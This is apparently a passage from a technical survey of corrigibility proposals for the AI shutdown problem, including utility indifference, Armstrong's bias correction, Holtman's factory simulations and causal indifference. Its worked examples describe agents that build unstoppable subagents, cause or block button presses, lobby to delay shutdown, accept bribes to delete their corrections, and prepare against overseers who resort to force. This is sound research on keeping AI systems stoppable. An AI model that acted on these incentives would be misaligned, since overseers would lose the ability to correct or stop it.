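The agent writes the disobedient software because the correction fully makes up for the 100 units it loses after a press, and also includes the unit it saved on the task. Theorem 6 shows more generally that the agent prefers an action that is even slightly better for the task to one that is better for shutdown by any amount. The probability of a press makes no difference, whereas without a correction the same agent would write the obedient software whenever that probability was above 1 in 101. When the press comes, the agent shuts itself down, as Theorem 3 guarantees. By then it would also prefer the machinery to stop, but the machinery is running the disobedient software and doesn't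 respond.

An agent would be indifferent to including obedient software that had no downside, so even a slight benefit from leaving it out would lead the agent to do so. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives a plausible example of such a benefit, which is that an AI system might find another use for the physical or computational resources of its shutdown button. The paper also examines a cruder form of indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system expects once it has reached a state where the button matters. It finds that this form also fails to make the system preserve shutdown in its subagents.

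Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributes part of the failure to the way Soares and colleagues model the agent. Their agent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. An agent whose reward function is a physical part of the world has a reason to protect it, because a successor with different goals would usually do worse by the agent's current goals. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how the agent would treat its own code. It is a weaker answer to the machinery example, where the agent's utility function stays intact and the correction itself makes disobedient software the better choice.

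Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can work under strong assumptions. Besides assuming that a press and its absence are always possible, they require that shutting down never leaves the human worse off on average than a neutral baseline. They also require that every first action which maximises E[U_N | B = 0] leaves the agent some way to obey and leaves the overseer vigilant, so that she still requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. With a large enough penalty for carrying on after a request, the agent then obeys every request it receives. These assumptions exclude the persuaded overseer and the unstoppable machinery, but not the arm that presses on tails, since a vigilant overseer may request more shutdowns than she needs to.

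The machinery example also shows that the five requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until a press comes must take the extra unit of task utility, even if doing so makes it harder to stop. So it can't also have an incentive to build only obedient subagents, unless their obedience doesn't reduce task utility. Soares and colleagues ask how much effort an agent should put into staying stoppable, and observe that "at all costs" is a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

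Soares and colleagues expected this failure to be harder to repair than the coin and the arm, because the design achieves its balance by compensating the agent for what it loses from a press. They say that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids the problem with the machinery, but that an agent built that way still takes bad gambles, as if it held false beliefs.

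## Holding the probability of a press fixed

The agent in the previous section plans as though no press will ever come. A designer could instead have it plan for both cases and fix how much each one counts. Let p be the probability of a press before the agent has done anything. The agent scores each action a as

p · E[U_S | B = 1; a] + (1 − p) · E[U_N | B = 0; a],

and keeps using the same p even if a changes the real chance of a press. Armstrong (2017), in *The best value indifference method (so far)*, calls this the evidential counterfactual. The two expectations still condition on whether a press comes, so the agent's actions can still change them.

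Suppose again that the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, p is 0.5, and manipulating the button lowers task utility by 1. Doing nothing scores 6. Blocking a press and causing one both score 5.5, because either manipulation lowers task utility to 9 and leaves both weights at 0.5.

### What a positive p changes

With p = 0, only E[U_N | B = 0; a] is left, which is what the agent in the previous section maximises when it chooses its first action. As Carey and Everitt note, that agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction, but a positive p gives it a reason to. In the construction example, the obedient software scores 49(1 − p) and the disobedient software scores 50(1 − p) − 100p, so the agent writes the obedient software whenever p is above 1 in 101. An agent with no correction has the same threshold but could get below it by making presses rarer, which an agent with a fixed p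 can't do.

The agent also ignores changes in the chance of a press that its designers might want it to consider. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about agents trained to be neutral about how long they run. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Suppose one method is worth 10 and leads the overseer to press in 10 percent of runs, while another is worth 11 and leads her to press in 99 percent, and that neither rate depends on how well the task goes. With p = 0.5 and shutdown worth 0, the agent scores the methods at 5 and 5.5, and picks the one that nearly always gets it stopped. An indifferent agent has to ignore some of these changes, since an agent that wanted to avoid presses could also do so by hiding what it was doing.

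### Half a chance of winning the lottery

Armstrong credits Benja Fallenstein with pointing out the more serious flaw, which involves a lottery. *Forum Digest* (2015), a guide to posts on an AI theory forum, lists Fallenstein's post as "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives".

Suppose a ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, so it is worth 0.001 on average. Let p be 0.5 and shutdown be worth 0. If the overseer presses in half of all runs, regardless of the draw, the ticket scores 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. Now suppose the agent builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The ticket then wins in every run without a press, so the score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The agent would choose this over a safe project worth 900, which scores only 450.

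| | Presses unrelated to the draw | Press unless the ticket wins |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of no press | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of a win, given no press | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Real chance of a win with no press | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Weight the agent gives to a win with no press | 0.0000005 | 0.5 |

In each column, the third number is the product of the first two. The device makes a win a million times likelier among unpressed runs, but it also makes unpressed runs 500,000 times rarer, so the actual probability of a win with no press only doubles. The frozen formula includes only the first change, because it fixes the total weight on "no press" at 0.5 but lets the agent choose which runs receive that weight.

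Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the design "naive utility mixing" and sets p at 0.25. In its example, an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The agent then acts as though it has cut the chance of a strike to 25 percent. According to the entry, the design does prevent one failure. An agent with no correction would try to get itself shut down if an asteroid would ruin the task but matter less to the shutdown utility, and an agent with this design has no such motive.

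A positive p also gives the agent an incentive, absent at p = 0, to make presses happen when shutting down is easy. Suppose the agent's machinery is lifting something half the time, and that stopping it during a lift has utility −100, while stopping it at rest has utility 0. Presses at random moments then give an average shutdown utility of −50. The agent can raise this average to 0, and its score by 25, by disabling the button during lifts, even though somebody may need to stop the machine then.

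Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the agent treats p as fixed, but may choose an action only if the real chance of a press, given that action, equals p. Arbital explains why there may be no such action. Suppose the asteroid strike is equally bad under both utility functions. If p is below 0.5, the agent's best plan is to press the button only if the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance of a press 0.99. If p is above 0.5, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 0.01. At 0.5 the two plans tie, but neither makes the real chance 0.5. Olah and Taylor settled on a proposal that intervenes on the button instead.

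### Armstrong's repair

Armstrong's solution was to keep the agent's probabilities accurate and adjust its goal. He treats the agent as learning which reward function is correct, with a press as evidence for U_S. Let q(h) be the probability, after a history h of actions and observations, that U_S is correct. An action a is unbiased if it leaves the expected value of q unchanged:

E[q(h′) | h, a] = q(h),

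where h′ is the history one step later. An unbiased action can still teach the agent something. It may move q up or down, as long as the movements cancel out on average. A biasing action pushes the average in one direction.

The repaired agent uses a modified weight, q′, which starts out equal to q. Before each step it calculates a corrective term,

b(a, h) = q′(h) − E[q(h′) | h, a],

and adds it to whatever q turns out to be: q′(h′) = q(h′) + b(a, h). The expected value of q′ then stays the same whatever the agent does. If the addition would push a weight below 0 or above 1, Armstrong uses the permitted weights that come closest, measured by average squared distance, and still have the right average.

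Suppose the agent does something that raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.75. The corrective term is −0.25. Normally q would be 1 after a press and 0 otherwise, so the corrected weights would be 0.75 and −0.25. The negative weight is not allowed, and the closest permitted pair is 2/3 and 0. After a press, the agent therefore maximises two thirds of U_S plus one third of U_N. In the simple version known as the translation counterfactual, 75 runs in 100 have a press, but only 50 of them count towards U_S. The other 25 count towards U_N, as do the 25 unpressed runs, which restores the original even split.

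Armstrong also mentions the simpler option of allowing negative weights. In this example, the agent would maximise 1.25 U_N − 0.25 U_S whenever no press came, and would gain 25 from machinery worth −100 under U_S. Arbital's discussion of an older design warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, and that warning seems to apply here too.

In the lottery, the repaired agent's utility function is U_N alone if the ticket wins. If the ticket loses, the weight on U_S is 1/(2(1 − 10⁻⁶)), or just over half, and the remaining weight is on U_N. The expected weight on each is still one half. The device now scores 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 0.001 instead of 500, and the agent no longer acts as though the ticket is likely to win.

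But 0.001 is still twice the ticket's score without the device. The difference is negligible when the prize is so unlikely, but suppose the ticket wins half the time and pays 10. If the device presses the button on a loss, the chance of a press stays at 0.5, so there is no bias and the corrective term is zero. The device still raises the score from 2.5 to 5. Armstrong's method stops the agent from betting on very unlikely events, but the agent still has a reason to make presses coincide with bad luck.

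Armstrong concedes that accumulated bias can leave the agent with a reward function its overseers did not want, and that the agent may then ignore the button. Suppose that, after the press in the example above, shutting down is worth 2 by U_S and 0 by U_N, while carrying on is worth 0 by U_S and 10 by U_N. With weights of two thirds and one third, shutting down scores about 1.3 and carrying on about 3.3, so the agent carries on. Armstrong replies that the agent will usually do better when people agree with its reward function, which discourages it from biasing the process. He adds that if it later manipulates people into agreeing, on average this only undoes its earlier manipulation. The second reply is not very reassuring, because an overseer deals with one agent on one occasion, and she may have had good reasons for disagreeing with it.

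### Taylor's questions

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Taylor tried to apply the method to the shutdown button, asking whether the agent could be certain of U_N until a press and certain of U_S afterwards. Under Armstrong's rule, the button would then have no effect. The weight on U_S would start at 0, so its average would have to stay 0. Since the weight can't be negative, it would be 0 in every run, including those with a press.

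Armstrong answered that the starting weight should be the chance of a press if the agent followed some default policy. How much a press counts then depends on that policy. If the default would lead to a press in 10 percent of runs, and the agent does something that raises this to 40 percent, a press gives U_S a weight of 0.25. The more the agent's departure from the default alarms its overseer, the less her press counts. Armstrong also said he was not completely sure what would happen after several actions that each changed the probability a lot.

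Taylor then asked about influence without bias. An agent could build a robot that flips a coin and presses the button on heads. If the chance of a press was already 0.5, the robot doesn't change it but takes the decision away from the overseer. Armstrong had simulated an intervention by tying the press to a rare physical event, and had argued that an agent could affect such a press only by biasing it. After Taylor's questions, he admitted that this was wrong. The agent cannot influence such an event at all, but it can influence the evidential counterfactual with or without bias.

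### Rigging and influencing a learned goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) made this distinction precise. It calls a learning process unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over what it might observe, is the same under every policy. It calls the process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

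The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either. It is still influenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the correct career depends on whom the child asks. If the child knows in advance that the parents will answer this way, the process is also riggable, because the child can determine which career is correct by choosing which parent to ask.

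A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

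An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process to its advantage. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so Armstrong's corrective term would be zero. But after the swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

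Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with a simple reinforcement learner on a small grid. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The father was closer than the mother. An agent that asked neither parent gave equal weight to both careers. A second, "counterfactual" agent took the correct career to be whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The researchers judged both agents by her answer.

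| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes official only when the agent hears it. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, so that "doctor" never becomes official. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

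Like the wristband robot in the first section, the second agent uses a counterfactual about its own default policy. Armstrong and colleagues show that such a counterfactual makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

This is harder to use for a shutdown button. The agent would shut down if the overseer would have pressed the button under the default policy, but it would ignore a press that she made only because of what the agent actually did. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the overseer can respond to the agent's behavior, the agent has some influence over her response, and removing that influence entirely means ignoring some of the presses that the button is meant for.

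## Correction functions computed at the moment of the press

An agent with the correction f(a1) builds an arm to press its own button on tails because a press gives it the average value of the unpressed runs, which may be much higher than the value of its own run. Several researchers have proposed calculating the correction when the button is pressed, based on the agent's situation at that point. The agent then receives the value it could still have achieved from there by carrying on with its task.

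### One correction for each history

In the three-step model, the new correction depends on the observation as well as the first action:

f(a1, o) = max_b U_N(a1, o, b) − max_b U_S(a1, o, b).

Here b is a possible second action, and max_b means the value of the best one. The agent still gets U_N without a press and U_S + f after one. It still shuts down after a press, but when it chooses its first action, it now maximises

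Σ_o p(o; a1) · max_b U_N(a1, o, b).

This sum includes the pressed runs at their real probability, and values each of them by how the task was actually going.

Suppose building the arm lowers the agent's score by 1. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction gives the agent what it would have got by carrying on after tails, which is −1. The expected score is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 for building the arm and 5 for watching the coin, so the agent doesn't build it. The old correction gave the agent 9 after tails as well.

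The arm moves the tails runs from the unpressed group to the pressed group, but a tails run is now worth the same in either group, so the agent gains nothing by choosing which runs end in a press. Committing to wreck a laboratory on tails, which scored 10 when the overseer always responded with a press, now scores −45 if the damage comes before the press. The agent also stops trying to talk its overseer out of pressing when it finds a loophole, because leaving her alone scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 and persuading her scores 54. It still wants to find loopholes, since the correction gives it the full 100 for each one, so she still has to notice them and press.

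The new correction also blocks the trick behind the lottery device in the previous section. In a version from a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, an agent gives equal weight to the pressed and unpressed cases. It will receive from 1 to 10 resources, and it presses the button only when it gets 10. If all ten numbers are equally likely, this raises its score from 5.5 to 7.5. With a separate correction for each observed number, the score stays at 5.5.

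A reader suggested the per-observation correction in 2014, in an online discussion of the paper by Soares and colleagues. The reader explained that, with this correction, the agent plans as if a press may come but won't change the agent's goal.

### Changing goals more than once

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the idea to an agent whose overseers want to replace one goal, u, with another, v. He imagined that their signal passes through a random process which almost always lets it through but very occasionally blocks it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

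v − E[v | u→v] + E[u | u→u] + C.

Here u→v means the change goes through, u→u means the random process blocks it, and C is the total of past corrections. The agent loses what it expects to gain from the new goal and receives what it would have expected from the old one.

Armstrong proved that this agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Each change leaves its expected total the same, so its overseers can change the goal repeatedly. The agent is also indifferent to which new goal it gets, and to whether somebody makes that goal easier or harder to achieve, provided that u is unaffected.

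But the agent doesn't plan for the change either. Suppose it can raise u by 5 now or by 6 next week, and knows it will have a new goal by then. Armstrong proved that it waits, so it gets neither. It would also give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. He regards this as a consequence of indifference rather than a design mistake, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

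Armstrong and O'Rourke proved a similar result for an agent that switches reward functions at a fixed time. Without a correction, the wristband robot from the first section scores 0.99 per customer by giving everyone a wristband and about 0.50 by giving them only to people who look old enough. The correction cancels the income from drinks, leaving only the penalties for wrong wristbands. The penalties average 1/200 if the robot gives everyone a wristband and 1/300 if it judges by appearance, so it judges by appearance.

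Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the correction is unstable. An agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no reason to keep it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the whole value of the new reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. If the new reward is positive, though, this also gives the agent a small reason to seek the switch when it can influence the switch's timing.

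### Holtman's car factory

Holtman ran simulations of an agent whose reward function is part of the world and can therefore change. His correction is

f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where x is the state of the world at the press. V_N(x) is the total reward that an agent with the original reward function would collect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and V_S(x) is the same for an agent with the new one.

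In his example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. In each step, the agent can either build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby the public to press earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, the public presses after the sixth step.

Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. With enough power, it delayed the press for all 25 steps. A fixed reward for electric cars after the press prevented lobbying only at exactly 2.0. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. With f_c, it never lobbied, and it built petrol cars for six steps before switching to electric ones.

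The corrected agent also made some strange investment decisions. In one run, it stopped work for the sixth step to double its future output of petrol cars, although it knew that the press was about to come and that it would never use the improvement. In another, it could upgrade the factory to build 20 electric cars per step instead of ten. It did not, because 20 electric cars are worth no more than ten petrol cars under the old reward function. It upgraded only when the new line could build 25.

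The agent also neglected equipment that it would need later. A process was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this by building one fewer car at step 3. The uncorrected agent prevented it, but the corrected agent did not and produced nothing after step 10.

Holtman repaired this with a second term, g_c, which subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with the new reward function could not earn at least 5 from the current state. It applies both before the press and in the imagined future used to compute the first term, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With g_c, the agent gave up the car and protected its equipment. It was also no longer indifferent between a second petrol line that it could stop and one that it couldn't. But g_c sets only a minimum, and above it the agent will still sacrifice any amount of post-press value for a slightly better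 result before the press.

Holtman proved that, in a broad class of simulated worlds, the agent with both terms acts exactly as the original reward function requires before the press and as the new one requires afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent's best action always preserves its reward function, and that nothing else in the world responds to which reward function the agent has. The first assumption can fail if somebody offers a bribe. An agent with f_c alone agreed to delete its correction in return for six petrol cars, and then began lobbying. Holtman raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars by penalising any change to the reward function, but warned that a very large penalty would make the agent easy to threaten.

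He says the design meets all five of the original requirements, but for the one about subagents he relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want machines they can stop and redirect. His g_c term does not make the agent build an engine plant that can be stopped, for example, because the new reward function penalises only finished petrol cars.

### Alice and Bob in London

In 2025 Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, arrived at a similar design and then recognised it in Armstrong's earlier work. His example has two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When somebody presses it, a device records where Bob is and adjusts his reward so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes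 from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10.

Slepnev claimed that this completely solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had called the problem unsolved in material accompanying their 2025 book on AI risk. They objected that balancing the two goals leads the AI to manage the news by frightening its user into pressing after every setback.

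Bob does not have this incentive. If he sprains his ankle and the bridge is now 40 minutes away instead of 20, the device bases his compensation on the 40 minutes. Frightening Alice into pressing gains him nothing and wastes time. The argument by Yudkowsky and Soares applies to the conditional correction but not to Slepnev's.

Soares had been more receptive to this approach in 2014. When a reader proposed a version of it, he replied with a variant that intervenes on the button and said it seemed to meet all the requirements in his paper, though he was not yet confident. He later accepted a counterexample to that variant.

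Slepnev's claim also depends on how one states the problem. Arbital requires that the agent want to keep its switch working and not want to cause or prevent a press. Bob doesn't meet the first requirement, because he will throw his radio away to walk slightly faster if a press counts only when the radio receives it.

### Paying Bob to prepare

Slepnev points out that Bob will not give up even a minute to take a route that passes close to both places. Suppose this route adds one minute to the walk to the bridge but would save 15 minutes if Alice pressed. Bob refuses it even if she is almost certain to press, because his payment would make up for the lost 15 minutes.

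*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that the difficulty extends beyond this payment scheme. It shows that no agent can robustly combine indifference to an event such as shutdown with a condition called "sane pure bets", which concerns choices between actions that make the event equally likely. Bob faces such a choice, since his route doesn't affect whether Alice presses.

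Another formula from the 2014 discussion does give Bob a reason to prepare. It uses a fixed weight, p, between 0 and 1:

- U = (1 − p) · U_N(a1, o, a2) + p · max_b U_S(a1, o, b) if B = 0
- U = p · U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) · max_b U_N(a1, o, b) if B = 1

In each line, the agent's second action affects only one of the two terms, so the agent pursues its task if there is no press and shuts down if there is one. If it chooses its second action well, both lines give the same total, so the agent gains nothing by changing whether a particular observation counts as a press.

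The mixture in the previous section also used a fixed p, but it averaged U_N over unpressed runs and U_S over pressed ones, whereas this one applies both utility functions to every run. As a result, a device that presses the button unless a lottery ticket wins no longer raises the ticket's score, and an agent has no reason to disable its button while its machinery is lifting something. Bob takes the detour if 15p > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1/16.

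However, a fixed p still doesn't reflect the real chance of a press. Bob takes the detour when p is 0.1, even if Alice has lost her button, and refuses it when p is 0.01, even if she phones to say that she is about to press.

Bob now also cares where Alice might send him, which he would not under Armstrong's correction. If she can still choose the second destination, persuading her to pick somewhere ten minutes closer is worth 10p to him.

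The reader who proposed the formula pointed out that a large enough task gain can outweigh any fixed weight on staying stoppable, and that the plans offering the largest gains are often the most dangerous. If p is 0.1 and building unstoppable machinery reduces shutdown utility by 100 units, the agent will build it for any task gain above about 11 units. The reader suggested that U_S should penalise larger failures more heavily, but the designer must then judge in advance how large those failures might be.

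### Whose estimate counts

The payment depends on an estimate of a journey that Bob never makes. Suppose he is 20 minutes from the bridge and knows of a street three minutes away that the device wrongly estimates to be only ten minutes from the bridge. If he walks there and gets somebody to press the button, the device counts his whole journey as 13 minutes. He gains £7, so he now has a reason to cause a press.

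Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by using the agent's own model of the world, even where it is wrong. An agent can't expect to gain from errors it doesn't know about. But the model has to stay current. Soares noted in 2014 that if a second agent inherited a utility function containing the first agent's expectations, it would probably try to exploit the errors in them. A single agent could do the same if it learned more after its designers had fixed the estimates. And if the agent reports its own estimate, it has a reason to exaggerate what it lost. Slepnev suggests that somebody who knows everything that happened could instead work out the compensation afterwards, but they would still have to judge how the abandoned journey would have gone.

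The timing of the estimate also matters. If Bob has to stop for five minutes to read Alice's message before the device records his position, each press costs him £5 and he will try to avoid her. The cruder form of indifference in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* has a similar fault, because the system may still avoid the state where the button matters.

### When the press is news

The correction is meant to reflect the same history without the press, but what the agent knows may depend on the press. Suppose Tower Bridge is closed on half of all days, and a closure lengthens Bob's journey from 20 minutes to 60. Alice hears about closures on the news and presses only on those days. Bob learns of a closure only from her press.

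If the device deletes the press from Bob's history and looks at otherwise identical days, it finds only days when the bridge was open. It then pays him for a 20-minute journey whenever Alice presses. He otherwise expects to average 40 minutes, so he would give up as much as £20 to make sure she hears the news and presses. He is managing the news again, even though the device calculates a separate payment for each history.

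If the device keeps the press in the history, it infers that the bridge is closed and pays him for a 60-minute journey. His average is 40 minutes whether or not Alice hears the news, so he has no reason to tell her. Holtman's and Armstrong's corrections both work this way, because Holtman's starts from a world in which the press has already happened and Armstrong's from one in which the overseers have sent the signal.

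But a press also has effects. Suppose the bridge is open, and Alice would catch Bob and hold him for half an hour if he ignored her press. Carrying on after her press would then take him 50 minutes instead of 20. If the device pays him on that basis, each press costs him £30, so he has a reason to hide from her or take her button. Armstrong mentions in a footnote that, when other people are involved, a failed change of goal may not be equivalent to having the same goal all along. Holtman likewise found that f_c does not remove incentives that come from the original reward function. His agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised that step's output by 1 percent, and left it alone when doing so lowered output by 1 percent.

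To pay Bob correctly, the device has to use what the press reveals about the bridge while ignoring what the press would lead Alice to do. To separate the two, it needs a model of what causes Alice to press and what her press causes, in addition to a record of what has happened so far.

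## Intervening on the button

In causal indifference, the agent has a model of what causes a button press and what a press causes, but it evaluates plans by setting the button's state directly, regardless of those causes. It estimates how well a plan would serve its task if the button were set to unpressed, and how well the same plan would serve shutdown if the button were set to pressed. It then maximises a weighted sum of the two. Taylor set out the design in a 2016 post that also described its two best-known faults.

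### A die that rarely sets the button

Taylor's construction uses a three-sided die. With a tiny probability, ε, the die makes an invisible mechanism hold the button up, however hard anybody pushes. With the same probability, it makes the mechanism push the button down, even if nobody has touched it. Otherwise the mechanism does nothing and the overseer decides whether to press the button. The agent can see the button but not the die.

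The agent receives q · U_N if the mechanism holds the button up, (1 − q) · U_S if the mechanism pushes it down, and 0 in all other cases, where q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its expected utility is therefore

ε · (q · E[U_N | do(B = 0)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(B = 1)]).

The die shares no causes with anything else, so looking only at the runs where it sets the button gives the same answer as intervening on the button. The factor ε multiplies every plan's score equally, so it does not affect the agent's choice. *Translation counterfactual* calls this the causal counterfactual, as opposed to the evidential one.

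Nearly all runs are worth 0 to this agent whatever it does, but it behaves sensibly in them because it can't distinguish them from the runs where its actions affect its utility. When the overseer presses the button, the agent sees that the button is down. Among runs where the button is down, the agent's actions affect its utility only if the mechanism pushed the button. U_S counts in those runs, so the agent shuts down. If it could see that the mechanism had done nothing, it would have no reason to shut down.

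Before the agent sees the button, it prepares for both goals. Taylor expected it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knew which goal to pursue. It has no reason to push or guard the button, because the mechanism overrides any force on it in every run that counts. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a similar agent, which will accept a small penalty to find out whether somebody has pressed its button. But if people leave the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid standing on it.

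### What the intervention repairs

The agent no longer builds an arm to press its own button when a coin lands tails. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 and q is 0.5. Watching the coin scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Building the arm reduces the 5 to 4, so it scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. The arm would still work in ordinary runs, but in the runs used to compute the score, the mechanism has already set the button, so the tails runs stay in the average. Armstrong's repair of the evidential counterfactual let an agent double its score on an even-odds ticket by arranging for a press after every loss. Here the ticket scores 2.5 either way.

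The agent also gives up some utility to keep its machinery stoppable. In the construction example with q = 0.5, the obedient software scores 24.5 and the disobedient software −25. The agent writes the obedient software whenever q is below 100/101, or about 0.99. As Taylor noted, a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, and the problem with the machinery then returns.

The evidential counterfactual gives the same threshold for the software, but it also rewards an agent for disabling its button while its machinery is lifting something. Under do(B = 1), nothing the agent does to the button changes how often a press comes during a lift, so the agent can improve its score only by making the machinery safer to stop, for example by having it lower its load first.

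### When indifference leads to safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt give parallel results for utility indifference (Proposition 16) and causal indifference (Proposition 17). In both, the shutdown utility is 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it carries on. Under each proposition's conditions, some value of k makes the agent obey while the overseer stays vigilant.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
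|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The overseer is vigilant after every first decision that maximises expected task utility given no press | The overseer is vigilant under the policies that score best once k is large |
| Ability to obey | Each of those first decisions leaves the agent a way to obey | At least one policy obeys |
| Effect of shutdown | No worse than neutral on average, under every policy | No worse than neutral on average, under the best-scoring policies |
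| Chance of a press | Above 0 and below 1 under every policy | No condition |
| Result | The agent obeys every request that actually occurs | The agent also obeys under do(B = 1) |

The difference in the second row matters most in practice. Under utility indifference, the correction cancels k, so a higher k cannot affect the first decision. The proposition therefore requires the assumption that the agent will still be able to obey afterwards. Under causal indifference, the agent takes k into account from the start.

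The proof for causal indifference assumes that every policy's expected task utility under do(B = 0) lies between −η and η. A policy that carries on with probability d under do(B = 1) scores at most η − kd, and an obedient policy scores at least −η, so the obedient policy scores higher if k is above 2η/d. The model allows only finitely many policies, so there is a smallest positive d, and a single k is large enough for every disobedient policy. If η is 10 and the least disobedient policy ignores 1 percent of forced presses, any k above 2,000 is enough.

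The stronger result in the last row rules out an agent like the one in the first section, which ignored the button and shut down whenever its task failed.

Both propositions assume, rather than show, that indifference keeps the overseer vigilant. In Carey and Everitt's manipulation case, the causally indifferent agent chooses the same policy as the utility-indifferent one.

The paper's statement of utility indifference also contains a misprint. Algorithm 1 gives the reward after a press as R^N + f, where R^N is the task utility and f is the correction. It should be R^S + f, where R^S is the shutdown utility. Because f is the same for every second action, an agent built from the printed formula would continue its task after a press. The algorithm's first line and the proof both use R^S correctly.

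### Bets that almost always lose

Taylor's first objection was that the agent will accept absurd bets. Suppose the overseer intends to press the button in half of all runs, and someone offers the agent a ticket for 0.4 units that pays 1 if the button's final state doesn't match her intention. Under do(B = 0), the ticket pays whenever she meant to press, and under do(B = 1), whenever she didn't. If both utility functions count the winnings equally, the agent expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. In reality the ticket pays only if the hidden mechanism acts against her, which has probability ε. If ε is one in a million, the agent loses 0.4 in all but one run in a million. It would keep buying such tickets at any price below 0.5.

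The agent can do this even if it knows that the button nearly always does what the overseer wants, because its utility function gives those runs no weight.

The agent can waste resources in the same way when nobody is selling tickets. Suppose that in every run of the failing task, the agent can prepare a recovery plan, which lowers its utility by 1. If the task fails and the agent carries on, the plan raises the value of the failed task from 0 to 8. Under do(B = 0), preparing the plan raises expected task utility from 8 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 8.6, so the agent prepares it. But the overseer stops the agent after every failure, so the agent never uses the plan.

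Soares's 2014 variant, which also intervenes on the button, was open to a related trick. Suppose the overseer is certain to press, and somebody asks the agent for 1 unit now in return for 2 units later if the button registers no press. The button registers no press under do(B = 0), so the agent expects the 2 units and accepts, then loses 1 unit when the overseer presses. If the offer depended on whether the overseer's hand moved, the agent would refuse, because her hand still moves under do(B = 0). Soares considered having the agent act as though nobody else could observe what the button registered, but thought this would be very hard to set up.

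### Overseers who turn to force

Yudkowsky pointed out a more dangerous problem to Taylor. When the mechanism holds the button up, people who try to press it will find that nothing happens, and they may try to stop the agent in some other way, such as with bombs (Taylor's example). The agent cares about what happens in these runs, so it has a reason to prepare for such attempts.

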